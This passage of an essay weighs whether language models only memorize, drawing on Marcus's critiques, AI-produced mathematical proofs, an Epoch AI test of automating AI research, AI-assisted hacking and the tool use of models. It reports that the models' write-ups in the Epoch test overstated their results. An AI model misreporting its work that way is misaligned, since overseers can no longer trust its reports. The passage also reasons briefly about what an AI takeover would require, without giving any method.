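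No model can have stored these proofs, since they didn't exist before the models wrote them. The models may have combined known steps, as Dziri and colleagues said of multiplication, but most human proofs do that too. If combining known steps counts as memorization, then a system that memorizes can still produce something new.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. His main points were:

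- Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months.
- The proof relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written for it.
- It was 250,000 pages long and had not yet produced any new techniques or general lessons.
- Computers can check mathematics in a way that isn't possible in most other fields.

He compared it to the 1997 victory of the chess computer Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov, which did not lead to much outside chess.

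The point about human guidance is fair for the Riemann hypothesis and the fluid equations, but not for the core algorithm for 3-SAT. The length of the proof soon mattered less because Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*. That would be about 1,100 pages at the same density. The comparison with Deep Blue is also weak, because IBM built that machine to play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model.

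### Why checking matters

Marcus's point about checking is his strongest. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, 5,000 attempts give it a 99.3% chance of at least one success. This helps only if something can pick out the correct attempt. Lean can do that for a proof, but no program can do it for a contract negotiation.

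This is why it matters how often the models failed. When OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that the company had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. He thought the system could be a real step toward AGI, or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that would not work outside mathematics. Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but he expected mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers to find some.

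Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested models on a problem where checking solutions is possible but expensive. The models had to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated the results.

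This is evidence that success in mathematics doesn't automatically carry over to other research, but it is weaker evidence for memorization. Two newer models already knew about the human method and did better, but they still didn't fully solve the task. If recall were all these models could do well, knowing the method should have been enough. The difficulty seems to lie at least partly in running experiments and judging their results. The evidence also comes from a single task, and many human researchers would fail to invent a comparable method.

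### Does danger require novelty?

Much of the harm AI can do doesn't require it to produce anything new. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) lists phishing, disinformation, surveillance and fake pornography, all of which a system could carry out by adapting familiar material. He also includes the wave of computer intrusions in October 2026 that some called "Black October".

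Hacking can require novelty, but a computer can check whether an attempt to enter a system worked, so an attacker, like a mathematician using Lean, can try thousands of times and keep the attempt that succeeds. The same is true of breaking a code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that US security agencies and eight technology companies responded to recent advances in cryptography by urging a rapid move to post-quantum encryption, which should also withstand quantum computers. He warns that anyone with a fixed list of what AI will be able to do is starting from a bad premise.

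Marcus (2026) argues in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that language models are too expensive and, above all, too unreliable to justify the trillions that companies are investing. He may be right about that, since a company usually needs its software to work every time, but an unreliable model could still be useful to an attacker, who may need it to work only once.

An AI takeover, by contrast, would presumably require long plans in unfamiliar situations, with no quick way to check each step and few chances to start again. The failures could be some reassurance about this risk, but only if they reflect a lasting limit. Leo Gao's predictions about combining facts show how hard that is to judge, since a model passed the easier of his two tests within three years.

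### What tool use proves

Critics and defenders of language models both cite tool use as evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly when it could run code, but not when it had to answer directly. On one reading, this shows that the network lacks a reliable algorithm of its own and depends on external code for one. McCoy and colleagues took a similar view of o1. They suggested that adding modules that run Python code might remove its sensitivity to probability, because those modules don't involve probabilistic judgments.

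Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, extends this to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its leaked source code included a 3,167-line program, largely if-then rules, with 486 branch points. Marcus therefore considers Claude Code neurosymbolic, meaning that it combines neural networks with the explicit rules of traditional AI. He sees its success as vindicating what he had recommended for 25 years, and as evidence that scaling no longer drives progress.

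On the other reading, judging the network alone makes little sense. *A Technical Analysis for AI/ML Practitioners* describes reasoning as "a system-level property, not a model-level one". The network generates a candidate answer, and a compiler, tests or another program checks it. People also rely on tools, and an accountant's use of a spreadsheet isn't normally taken as evidence that they have only memorized accounting.

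The readings concern different questions, so they conflict less than they appear to. Removing a network's tools is the right way to test what it has learned. Even then, a model that can write a correct program for a task, as some did for the Tower of Hanoi, has some general knowledge of the task. The rules in Claude Code are also weaker evidence for Marcus's view than they seem, because a program around a model may help organize its work without containing a method for solving the user's problem.

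Capability and risk depend on the whole system, because anyone who uses a model for serious work, or for an attack, can give it tools. Marcus may be right that language models on their own are stuck and that adding symbolic tools gets around the obstacle. Companies already sell models with those tools, so a limit on pure language models would do little to delay dangerous systems.

Marcus does not think tools are enough. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he calls the neurosymbolic approach a starting point, not a panacea. He believes trustworthy AI also needs explicit knowledge, better reasoning and models of how the world works. The reversal curse and failures at long multiplication can't show whether those require new inventions or will emerge from more training of existing systems.
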